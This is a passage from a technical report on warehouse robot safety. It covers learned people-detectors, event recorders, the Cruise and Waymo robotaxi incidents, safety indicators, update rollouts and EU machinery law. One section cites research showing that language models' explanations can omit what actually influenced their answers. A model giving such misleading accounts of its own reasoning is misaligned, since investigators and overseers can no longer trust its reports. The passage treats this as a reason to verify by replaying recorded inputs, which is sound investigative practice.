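The cautious approach is to keep AI components out of the stopping function, so that a stop depends only on the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to trust the AI as little as possible, and the aircraft rule against relying directly on untrusted data. However, the scanner has blind spots, which may matter more as robots take on more varied work near people.

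The alternative is to let a learned component detect people and to put safety-rated hardware and checks around that component. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers such a system, Halos for Robotics. Its computer, IGX Thor, combines AI processors with a "safety island", a small, physically isolated processor with its own power and clock. One version of the Halos software also runs AI programs and safety-critical programs in separate virtual machines. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the computer and software into its own system for detecting people.

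NVIDIA says that two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have confirmed compliance with the relevant safety standards for both vehicles and robots. Because this is NVIDIA's own account, a buyer should ask for the certificates and check what they cover. NVIDIA also says that its robotics middleware and some of its development tools are not yet for safety applications. Agility is joining NVIDIA's inspection lab, but that lab is not independent when it assesses NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA says it leads the groups responsible for IEC 61508, a central standard for safety-related electronics, and for a new specification on AI in safety functions. These roles are evidence of expertise, but they are also a reason to want assessors with no stake in the result.

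The hardware rating does not cover the detector's accuracy. NVIDIA describes the safety island as capable of SIL 3, which, for a function in continuous use, means fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 10 million hours. The fleet would have such a failure less than once in 50 years. Suppose, as in the accelerated tests, that someone steps out in front of a robot once in every 500 robot hours, and that the learned detector misses one person in 1,000. The fleet has 400 such encounters a year, so the detector would miss someone about once every two and a half years, even if every processor worked correctly.

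Researchers are trying to make a learned component's errors easier to catch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea from control to perception and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, because copies of the same program tend to fail together. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows even the backup controller to be a neural network, provided that a runtime check confirms its commands are safe. In the paper's case study, this architecture prevented collisions among F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check still depends on knowing where the other aircraft are, whereas a warehouse robot may be wrong about where people are.

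If the learned detector can only add stops and can never cancel one triggered by the scanner, then when it misses a person, the robot is about as dangerous as it would be without the detector. The main drawbacks are false alarms, any harm from stopping at a bad moment, and the chance that staff come to rely on the detector. The fleet's operator could adopt a detector limited in this way on fairly modest evidence.

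The evidence has to be much stronger if the component lets the robot drive faster or work closer to people. NVIDIA promotes one Halos design, which monitors the site with fixed cameras, partly as a way to help robots work more efficiently alongside people. If the site's operator raised the speed limit whenever the cameras detected no one in an aisle, the robot would be moving faster around anyone they missed. To justify the higher limit, the operator would need a miss rate for people in its own aisles, including people kneeling on pallets, measured by an assessor who doesn't sell the system.

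## Recording events so that an incident can be reconstructed

When robot 37 hit a shelf, engineers could look up its software, map and calibration in the traceability record, but not whether a wheel had slipped. To find that out, they need an event recorder, an on-board store of data used to reconstruct incidents.

### Signals, clocks and triggers

The right sampling rate depends on how quickly a signal can change. The fleet's brakes have to engage within 0.25 seconds, and a recorder that samples ten times a second would take only two or three readings in that time. At 100 samples a second, it can measure how long the brakes take to engage to within about 10 milliseconds.

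| Signal | Rate | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speeds, joint positions, motor currents and brake state | 100 a second | Did the robot do what the software commanded? |
| Laser scans | Every scan, 20 a second | Did anything enter the protective zone? |
| Camera video | 30 pictures a second | What was in front of the robot? |
| Decision records | 10 a second, and at every change of decision | Why did the software choose this movement? |
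| Stop buttons, faults and remote commands | At every change | Did a person or a fault intervene? |

These signals need a common clock. If the scanner's clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead of the brake controller's, a normal stop can look as if the brakes engaged before the scanner detected anything. The components should synchronise their clocks regularly, and the recorder should log the remaining error. It should also number its entries, so that investigators can put them in order even if a clock jumps.

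A trigger is a condition that makes the recorder save detailed data permanently. Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that ordinary car crash recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian may leave no recording. Similarly, a robot arm can bruise someone's wrist while jolting the robot less than driving over a door sill does. The fleet's triggers should therefore include safety stops, hard braking, monitor alarms, power loss and a button for workers, as well as impacts.

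The recorder must also capture data from before the trigger, so it has to record continuously and overwrite what nobody needs. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that a UN working group agreed on a recording window for vehicle rollovers, from 2.5 seconds before the event to 0.3 seconds after. That is too short for a robot that may hit someone and then move again. The fleet's recorder should save at least the minute before a trigger and keep recording until the robot is at rest and a person has closed the incident.

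### A minimal decision record

Each decision record describes one choice of movement. In this example, the model asks for more speed than the clear distance allows:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:12:03.40, with a clock error of up to 1 ms |
| Inputs | Numbers and hashes of the latest images and laser scan |
| Proposed action | Drive forward at 1.2 m/s |
| State estimate | Position on map 31, speed 1.0 m/s, 0.80 m clear ahead |
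| Active limits | Safe speed of 1.04 m/s, maximum load of 10 kg |
| Monitor values | Scan is 40 ms old, wheel and scanner distances agree within 1 cm |
| Decision | Reduce the speed to 1.0 m/s |
| Fallback | Controlled stop available but not used |
| Software version | Hash of the robot's signed manifest |

For the runtime checks described earlier, Or proposes a similar record that adds the times when the model proposed the action, when the check decided and when the robot became committed to moving. These times would show whether a correct decision came too late. Or's list has no separate field for what the machine did next, so the fleet also needs the motor data. A command to drive at 1.0 metres per second doesn't prove that the wheels turned at that speed.

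The record refers to images by number because a single picture would take up far more space than the rest of the record. Once the company deletes the video, investigators can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to restore a lost one. If no copy survives, they have only the software's conclusions about the scene and no way to check them.

### How much data to keep

If each robot's cameras produce 40 megabits (5 MB) of video a second, each robot would produce 18 GB an hour and 36 TB over a 2,000-hour year. The fleet of 100 robots would produce 3,600 TB a year.

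Saving a 2 kB decision record ten times a second produces 72 MB an hour, or 144 GB per robot per year. The video takes 250 times as much storage, so the company can keep every decision record and save only selected video.

Each robot could store its recent video on a 1 TB drive, which holds about 55 hours, or nearly seven shifts, before new video overwrites the old. The recorder would save the minute before and the minute after each trigger, which takes 600 MB. The pick monitor described earlier raises about 12 alarms per robot per day, nearly all of them false. Saving video for every alarm would take 1.8 TB per robot per year. Including the decision records, the total would be about 1.9 TB per robot per year instead of 36 TB.

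A recorder can therefore easily handle a number of false alarms that would overwhelm a human reviewer, so the company can make its recording triggers much more sensitive than the alarms it sends to people.

### Incidents this policy would miss

Robot 41's near miss set off no alarm, so it would not have triggered a recording. The video would have survived only if the worker reported the incident within about seven shifts. After that, engineers would have had only decision records with no mention of a person. Even the video would not have shown the worker when the arm began to move, because she was outside the camera's view. A cheap wide-angle camera that feeds only the recorder would cover areas outside the model's view.

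Some incidents also begin long before the trigger. If a robot stacks a carton badly and the carton falls 20 minutes later, the saved minute shows the fall but not the mistake. In other incidents, the harm comes much later, as when a robot gently scrapes a shelf support and the support gives way after three weeks. A trigger can also fail because a part it depends on, such as a contact sensor, has failed.

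Saving one random minute of video per hour would help with frequent problems and would take up 600 GB per robot per year. It would do little for rare problems. If a brief, unnoticed event happens 20 times a year across the fleet, the chance that the sample contains even one occurrence is less than 30%.

### Protecting the recording

A recorder that writes to its drive every five seconds can lose up to the last five seconds of data if the power fails suddenly. A small backup battery gives it time to finish writing. Fire is harder to protect against, and UNECE lists fire-resistant storage among the questions that the UN group had not resolved by February 2026.

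The fleet can reduce both risks by sending copies over the warehouse network. Decision records from all 100 robots need 16 megabits a second, which is practical. Continuous video would need 4,000, so most of it has to stay on the robots.

The chained hashes described earlier reveal a change to one entry, but someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Each robot could therefore send its latest hash once a minute to an outside party, such as an insurer, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes held there. The company should also separate permission to view recordings from permission to delete them, and log every file that anyone opens.

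### DSSAD and the ethical black box

Vehicle regulators are developing a recorder for driverless vehicles, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Chen and Hynd, who advised the UK government on its contents, describe two kinds of data. The first is a set of time-stamped flags for events such as:

- the automated system taking or giving up control
- a request for a person to take over, and any action to prevent an unsafe takeover
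- an emergency manoeuvre, or the start of a fallback to a stable stop
- a detected collision
- a severe fault in the sensors, the automated system or the vehicle.

The second kind is time-series data, which the system records in more detail once a triggering event occurs. Across both kinds, DSSAD covers the operator's status and inputs, the surroundings and the system's health. The flags help establish who was responsible at the time, and the time-series data help explain how the system responded.

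Chen and Hynd's team chose the essential data with help from collision investigators, then described plausible incidents to show why an investigator would need each item. The fleet's engineers could use robot 37's collision to check their own list of signals. If the signals on the list can't distinguish a slipping wheel from an outdated map, the engineers need to add another.

The rules have been in development since 2025. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum endorsed guidance in June 2025, according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), and draft text for a regulation on automated driving followed in September. In February 2026, the working group was still examining how much DSSAD overlaps with ordinary crash recorders.

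*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. Winfield and Jirotka argue that investigators need these data to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who is accountable. Continuous recording suits a warehouse robot better than event flags alone, because a silent failure may never raise a flag.

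### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Some robot models can also explain their actions in words. An explanation such as "I moved because the aisle was clear" takes little storage and may give investigators a lead. But the explanation is another output of the model, and it may not describe the computation that produced the movement.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a language model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues rearranged example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to answer "(A)" to new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but caution is still warranted because a fluent explanation can be inaccurate.

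With recorded inputs, engineers can load the same weights, replay the images and test directly whether the model proposes the same movement. They can then change one thing, such as the colour of the pallet wrapping, and run it again. If the proposed movement changes, the colour affected it, regardless of the explanation. For a model that samples randomly, the recorder also has to store the random seed, the number that makes the sampling repeatable.

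### The Cruise collision: what the car recorded and concluded

The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) filed reports of two investigations with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Both worked for Cruise, and Exponent relied on Cruise's data. Koopman (2024) combines their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and is more critical of the car.

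At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | What the sensors recorded | What the software concluded | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the car's lane | She will be clear in time | Accelerated |
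| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Neither will enter the car's lane | Held its speed of 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 to 0 | She lands 21.5 feet ahead | Something is occupying the road | Sent a braking command at −0.25 |
| 0 to 1.78 | The front bumper hits her | The impact was on the side | Braked to a stop |
| 1.83 onwards | A side camera shows her legs | The car should pull over | Drove on at up to 7.7 mph |
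| 3.8 to 8.8 | The wheels turn at different speeds | The car has a wheel problem | Stopped after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. It attributed the second movement mainly to the car misidentifying where the impact was. The car registered a side impact and looked for a place to pull over, whereas it would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

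The car's perception failed, and its fallback made that failure dangerous. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving. According to Fortune (2024), the car had already begun to pull over by the time the staff received a three-second video of the collision.

From the event flags alone, the car would have appeared to detect a side collision and respond as planned. The camera data showed that this conclusion was wrong. The sampling rate also mattered, because the first stop lasted only about 0.05 seconds and a recorder that sampled speed ten times a second could have missed it.

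It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent writes in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman cites a calculation in the body of Exponent's analysis in which braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres a second, and had 6.6 metres in which to stop. Braking at 8 m/s² would have taken 4.2 metres and left about 0.28 seconds for any delay. At 6 m/s², that margin falls to 0.11 seconds. The answer therefore depends on the road's grip and how quickly the system could react.

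### Four hours with an unwatched video

The car recorded the whole event. The failure was in getting the recording to the people who needed it. Three minutes after the collision, the car sent a 14-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. Cruise's managers used it to argue that the Nissan had caused the accident, which was true but incomplete.

The company began copying the car's data at 1:30 a.m. A 45-second video that included the dragging was ready at 2:14, but the system did not notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved again, and posted this at 3:45.

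The remote staff had known more from the start. In interview notes from Cruise's own review, one said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another reported seeing the car pull over. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to them before that review, more than a week after the incident. Koopman adds that the reports mention downloading the car's data but no methodical procedure for preserving other evidence, such as the car's configuration and communication logs.

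The company could avoid the first two problems if the fleet's recorder sent an alert as soon as a clip was ready and marked any clip that ended before the robot had finally stopped. It would still need a rule requiring someone to interview the people on duty that day.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the time Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with the mayor's office, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), staff tried to play the full video and waited for questions, but the presenter's internet connection kept interrupting it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those meetings. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruptions and asked about the dragging.

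NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the DMV did not receive it until 13 October. Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after the staff knew it had not.

Cruise had the evidence but did not explain it, so better sensors or a better recorder would not have fixed this. Better records could, however, have settled the dispute over which video the DMV had seen, which Quinn Emanuel's forensic review couldn't determine. A company can prevent such uncertainty by giving the regulator a copy of the video with a written summary of the main facts, and logging the video's hash.

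The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. GM later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and resources needed to expand it.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, although the firm found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV missed the dragging. The firm did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024) notes that GM was one of its clients and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In January 2024, Smart Cities Dive reported investigations by the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In November 2024, the Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation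 and would pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise's admission makes it hard to accept the firm's account of intent as final.

### Privacy of workers and bystanders

The fleet's cameras film people at work all day. Even without video, a supervisor could use decision records that list the position of everyone nearby to see how long a worker rested or whom she talked to. If workers expect this, they may avoid reporting near misses. Robot 41's near miss came to light only because a worker reported it. The company should therefore bar the use of recordings for discipline or performance reviews, and give supervisors no routine access.

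Withholding evidence to protect privacy can also hinder an investigation. A Cruise contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Someone told him to bring his phone to the company instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the injured woman. The pictures reached the incident database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees later opened the database, but it didn't record which pictures they viewed, so investigators couldn't tell who had seen the evidence. Uploading the pictures immediately to a restricted folder with a viewing log would have protected both her privacy and the evidence.

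Blurring faces is a reasonable compromise for routine reviews, because posture and distance usually matter more. But investigators sometimes need to know where a person was looking, so the company could keep an encrypted copy of the original recording that opens only with two keys, one held by the safety manager and the other by a workers' representative.

Sound is more intrusive because it captures conversations, though it can be useful evidence. The remote worker heard the bumps, but Cruise's 45-second video had no audio. The fleet's recorder could keep just the last ten seconds of sound in memory and save them if there is physical contact.

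Deciding how long the robots should keep video before overwriting it is harder. Someone may report a sore wrist two weeks after a robot bumped it. Keeping ten shifts of video would take 1.44 TB per robot, so storage is a weak reason for deleting it sooner. Privacy is a better reason, especially for visitors and delivery drivers who never agreed to be filmed. Whatever period the company chooses, anyone who reports an injury should be able to have the relevant video preserved at once, without approval from the managers whose decisions it might call into question.

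## Watching the fleet and releasing updates

In its safety case, the company predicts that the sensors will detect people early enough and that the brakes will stop each robot within the calculated distance. Once the robots are at work, the company can count how often these predictions fail. A safety performance indicator is a measured rate, such as near misses per 100,000 hours, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

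### Choosing the indicators

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Type of sign |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect people early enough | People first detected closer than 2.45 m in an open aisle, per 1,000 encounters | Early |
| The safety controller acts in time | Brake engagements slower than 0.25 s, per 1,000 stops | Early |
| The brakes stop the robot within the calculated distance | Stops longer than calculated, per 1,000 stops | Early |
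| The arm stays still while anyone is within reach | Near misses per 100,000 hours | Early |
| The robot stops before any part of it touches a person | Contacts and injuries per 100,000 hours | Late |

Injuries matter most, but they are too rare for the company to detect a problem in time by counting them. If there were one injury for every 50 near misses, a fleet with four near misses a year would injure someone about once every 12 years.

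Monitors raise alarms, and people step in to stop, steer or free a robot, much more often than near misses occur. These alarms and interventions are also less closely linked to injury, because most of the fleet's pick alarms are false and many interventions just free a stuck robot. Ando recommends counting interventions and also recording how complex each recovery was and how much mental effort it took.

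Everyone who counts near misses has to use the same definition, such as "a moving part came within 20 centimetres of a person". Robot 41's arm passed ten centimetres from the worker, so it would count. With a vaguer definition, such as "a dangerous approach", whoever was on shift would have to decide whether it counted.

### How many near misses are too many?

Suppose the company accepts 2 near misses per 100,000 hours. The fleet works 50,000 hours in a quarter, so at that rate it would average one near miss per quarter. If near misses occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of exactly k in a quarter is e^(−1) ÷ k!, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1.

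| Near misses in 50,000 hours | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% |

The company should agree before the quarter begins how it will respond to near misses and to contact with people, because managers can otherwise usually find a reason to discount a near miss. After three near misses, the safety manager might look for a common cause. After four, the robots would slow down near people, and the company would release no new features until engineers had found the cause. If a robot touched someone, every robot would stop doing that type of work.

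Engineers should still investigate every near miss. A single video of an arm swinging over a worker disproves the claim that the arm stays still, whatever the number of near misses.

The 1.9% is the chance that a fleet at the accepted rate will reach four near misses in a quarter, not the chance that a fleet with four near misses is still at the accepted rate. The limit can also miss a large increase in risk. If the true rate quadrupled to 8 per 100,000 hours, the fleet would still have a 43% chance of three or fewer near misses in a quarter.

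The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check of the data. A 1.9% chance each quarter becomes 7.4% over a year and 21% over three years. If the company checks the latest 50,000 hours every day, the chance over a year rises to roughly 15%, because any three-month stretch can now break the limit. Watching more indicators also raises the chance. With ten independent indicators, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm per quarter, at least one will give a false alarm in 18% of quarters.

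Raising the quarterly limit to five near misses would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 1.5%. But a fleet at four times the accepted rate would then reach the limit in only 37% of quarters, down from 57%. The company could add a yearly limit of nine, which a fleet at the accepted rate would reach in 2.1% of years and a fleet at four times that rate in 98%. An alarm from the yearly limit may come too late to prevent an injury, so the company probably needs both limits.

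### When a lower number means more danger

Near-miss reports can fall without the robots becoming any safer. Suppose a supervisor starts asking workers to fill in a two-page form after each near miss, and reports fall from four a year to one. Engineers can compare the reports with data from the event recorders, which nobody has to submit. If the recorders show as many hard stops close to people as before, workers are probably leaving some near misses unreported. Recorded interventions can also fall if staff push a stuck robot free without logging it.

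The numbers can also improve because the robots have moved to easier work. Suppose the company opens a second, quieter warehouse and moves many of its robots there:

| | Busy site | Quiet site | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours, first year | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Interventions per 1,000 hours, first year | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Share of hours, second year | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Interventions per 1,000 hours, second year | 12 | 3 | 5.7 |

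The fleet's overall rate falls by about a third even though both sites get worse. The company should therefore report each site separately and, where it can, calculate the rate per opportunity for harm instead of per hour. For the arm, an opportunity for harm is each approach to a pallet that has a person beside it.

The robots can't count encounters with people they fail to detect, so this figure may leave out the same people the safety system misses. An observer could check it by counting encounters during a random sample of shifts.

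### From new weights to the whole fleet

Suppose engineers have trained weights 17 to grip shrink-wrapped cartons better than weights 16. They begin with an impact analysis, listing everything the change could affect. They can follow the links in the traceability record from the weights to the requirements and tests, but they also need to think about indirect effects. For instance, if the new weights make the robot brake more often, its brakes will wear out sooner.

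Next, engineers choose which tests to repeat. They should repeat every test that depends on the model, plus a fixed set for all releases that includes scenes from past near misses. Ando's proposed update tests check timing as well as competence and safety, because a slower model lets the robot travel further before it reacts. Engineers should also keep some scenes hidden from the people who train the model, because a model repeatedly tuned to the same scenes may pass those tests without being safer elsewhere.

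The robots can then run weights 17 in shadow mode, in which weights 16 still control the machine and the computer logs the movement commands that weights 17 produce from the same images. If the two versions disagree substantially in 0.5% of the fleet's 120,000 weekly picks, engineers have 600 cases a week to review, starting with those in which weights 17 would have moved the machine towards a person.

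Like a test on recorded images, shadow mode can't show how small errors would add up over several movements. The second model also needs spare computing power, or it may delay the model in control.

In a limited release, five robots might use weights 17 for four weeks, or 800 hours in total. Even if the new weights caused ten times the accepted rate of near misses, there would be an 85% chance of seeing none. The company therefore needs to track something more frequent, such as interventions. If robots normally need 5 interventions per 100 hours, the company should expect 40 in those 800 hours, and 54 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If the new weights doubled the rate, the count would almost certainly reach 54. These figures assume that interventions are independent. They may come in clusters, as when one spill stops several robots, so the chance of a false alarm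 is probably higher than 2%.

Before the release begins, the company should write its criteria for rolling back to the previous version. It might roll back after any contact with a person, any arm movement while someone is within reach, or the 54th intervention. Ando lists rollback success as evidence of readiness, which is a good reason to rehearse a rollback.

A rollback has to restore a complete approved combination, or it could create a robot like number 37, whose weights and map nobody had approved together. If weights 17 also corrected a danger, restoring weights 16 would bring that danger back. The company would then have to restrict the robots' work until it had a better version.

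### How much evidence survives new weights?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions against presuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. Retraining can alter many weights at once, so training on shrink-wrapped cartons might change how the arm moves near people. On the strictest reading, weights 17 start with no operating record.

But if the company releases new weights every quarter, each version will run for only 50,000 hours. Even if a version has no failures in that time, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about one in 17,000 hours. Some of the evidence from older versions may still apply, because successive versions share most of their training, pass many of the same tests and run behind the same safety controller. Hobbs and colleagues' argument for runtime assurance supports keeping the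 evidence about that controller, but not the evidence about the model.

The company can sort its evidence by what each result depends on:

| Evidence | After a change of weights |
|---|---|
| Brake tests and the proof of the speed limiter | Keep, if the speed and load limits are unchanged |
| Scanner detection tests | Keep |
| Timing tests of the safety controller | Repeat if it shares a network or processor with the model |
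| Staged approaches to a pallet | Repeat |
| Thresholds for failure detectors | Recalibrate |
| Fleet hours without an injury | Use as a rough starting estimate |

The disagreement is mainly about the last row. Pooled hours are reasonable evidence about the overall injury rate if each update is small, but they can't rule out a new fault in a specific situation. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A release the following month introduced a fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

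### Waymo and the stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its 20 August release changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Engineers who examined only the new prediction code could easily miss this, because the decision to move came from the older feature.

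Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. On 30 October, Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule.

Other people were finding cases too. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a bus, close to students getting off. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded violations, and the school district documented 19 of them in a letter. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, Topka (2025) cited the letter and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and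 whether it would file a recall.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the software version in each incident, which would help show whether updated cars still failed. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let the agency calculate an overall incident rate.

Waymo updated its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. It also reports that the Austin district told NHTSA about five violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

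Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet. *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* (CBT News) says the district reported a violation on 1 December, which a delayed update can't explain. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) says Austin had documented 23 incidents by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. That count begins three months before the August release, so some of the nine may have had a different cause.

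One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigation agency. Correcting the priority-vehicle feature would not have prevented this. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be fair, but careless drivers are a low standard for a safety case.

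In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents. A query is not a finding that the fix failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

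Neither statement gives a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the update. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six months of school, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had halved. Citations also undercount violations, because somebody has to record each one and the police have to act on it. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March. Incidents per bus encounter for each software version would be much better evidence, but NHTSA requested only each car's total number of encounters, without a breakdown by version.

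### Using field evidence to permit more

A company with a good operating record will want its robots to do more, such as carry heavier cartons or work around visitors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, where nothing supports a claim of trustworthiness, to T5, where a system stays trustworthy through controlled changes. Each level applies to a particular system, task, body and environment, so the fleet wouldn't automatically keep its level in a second warehouse. The levels are meant for comparing systems and planning research and deployment, not for certification.

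Ando proposes a deployment-evidence card that reports details including the robot's body, the site, the number of trials and interventions, the slowest response times, the update status and known exclusions. A company may write "not measured" in a field so that readers don't assume the result was good. Ando also treats safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the site's limits as gates, so a robot that fails any one of them isn't ready, however well it does its tasks.

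Neither proposal yet shows that robots with better grades or cards injure fewer people. Ando suggests testing this by recording a robot's results at the start of a pilot and checking whether they predict later interventions and failures. If the results don't predict them, the measures need to change.

A robot's record covers only the conditions in which it has already worked. If the carton limit rose from 10 kg to 12 kg, engineers could keep much of the evidence and repeat the braking, lifting and gripping tests. But 200,000 hours around trained adults are weak evidence that the robot is safe around a visiting child, who is shorter and may run towards it. Allowing child visitors would require new hazard analysis, staged tests with child-sized dummies and a period of supervised operation.

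Companies also need to be able to narrow the permitted conditions quickly. In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it investigated the causes of problems, including its cars' behaviour around construction zones. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). In November, California barred its cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the US and filed another recall, with the fix for closed lanes still unfinished.

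The later incidents may have had different causes, and Waymo may have tested the June update in simulation. Still, nine days is a short time to gather road evidence about unusual lane closures. A company could decide in advance how many construction zones its updated cars must handle correctly under supervision before returning to normal service. To show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than 1% of such zones, they would have to handle about 300 in a row correctly, and those zones would have to be varied enough to represent the closures the cars will meet later.

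## Legal duties and outside assessment

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require makers of robots and other machines to build in some of the record-keeping described so far. It replaces a directive from 2006 and covers machines from chainsaws to warehouse robots, but leaves most road vehicles to separate laws.

Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, meet essential health and safety requirements, keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine complies. Suppose the fleet works in an EU warehouse, and the company bought its robots from a manufacturer but fine-tunes their model itself.

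### Which robots, and whose duty?

The start date applies to each machine separately. If the manufacturer supplied 60 of the robots in 2026 and 40 in February 2027, only the 40 supplied in 2027 have to meet the new requirements, even if all 100 are identical. The company would still be wise to keep the same records for all of them, since the older robots are no safer.

The company itself takes on the manufacturer's duties if it makes a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. The change has to meet all of these conditions:

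- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* warns that a company that fine-tunes a robot's model may become its manufacturer in this way. That is possible, but the last condition rules out many updates. New weights that only improve the robot's grip on shrink-wrapped cartons would not meet it, but weights that make the arm swing wider, so that each robot needs another scanner connected to its safety controller, probably would. Leaving the scanner out would not exempt the company, because the condition depends on what the change requires. The company would have to assess the modified robots and declare on its sole responsibility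 that they comply.

### What the robot has to record

The regulation's requirements on records are in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of Annex III. An assessor can check most of these requirements on a parked robot.

| Requirement | What it means for the fleet | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine identifies the software it needs to operate safely, at any time and in an easily accessible form (1.1.9) | Each robot can show its installed versions | Pick a robot, read its versions and compare their hashes with the signed manifest |
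| The machine collects evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its software or configuration (1.1.9) | The robot logs a new speed limit as well as new code | Lower the speed limit slightly and look for the entry |
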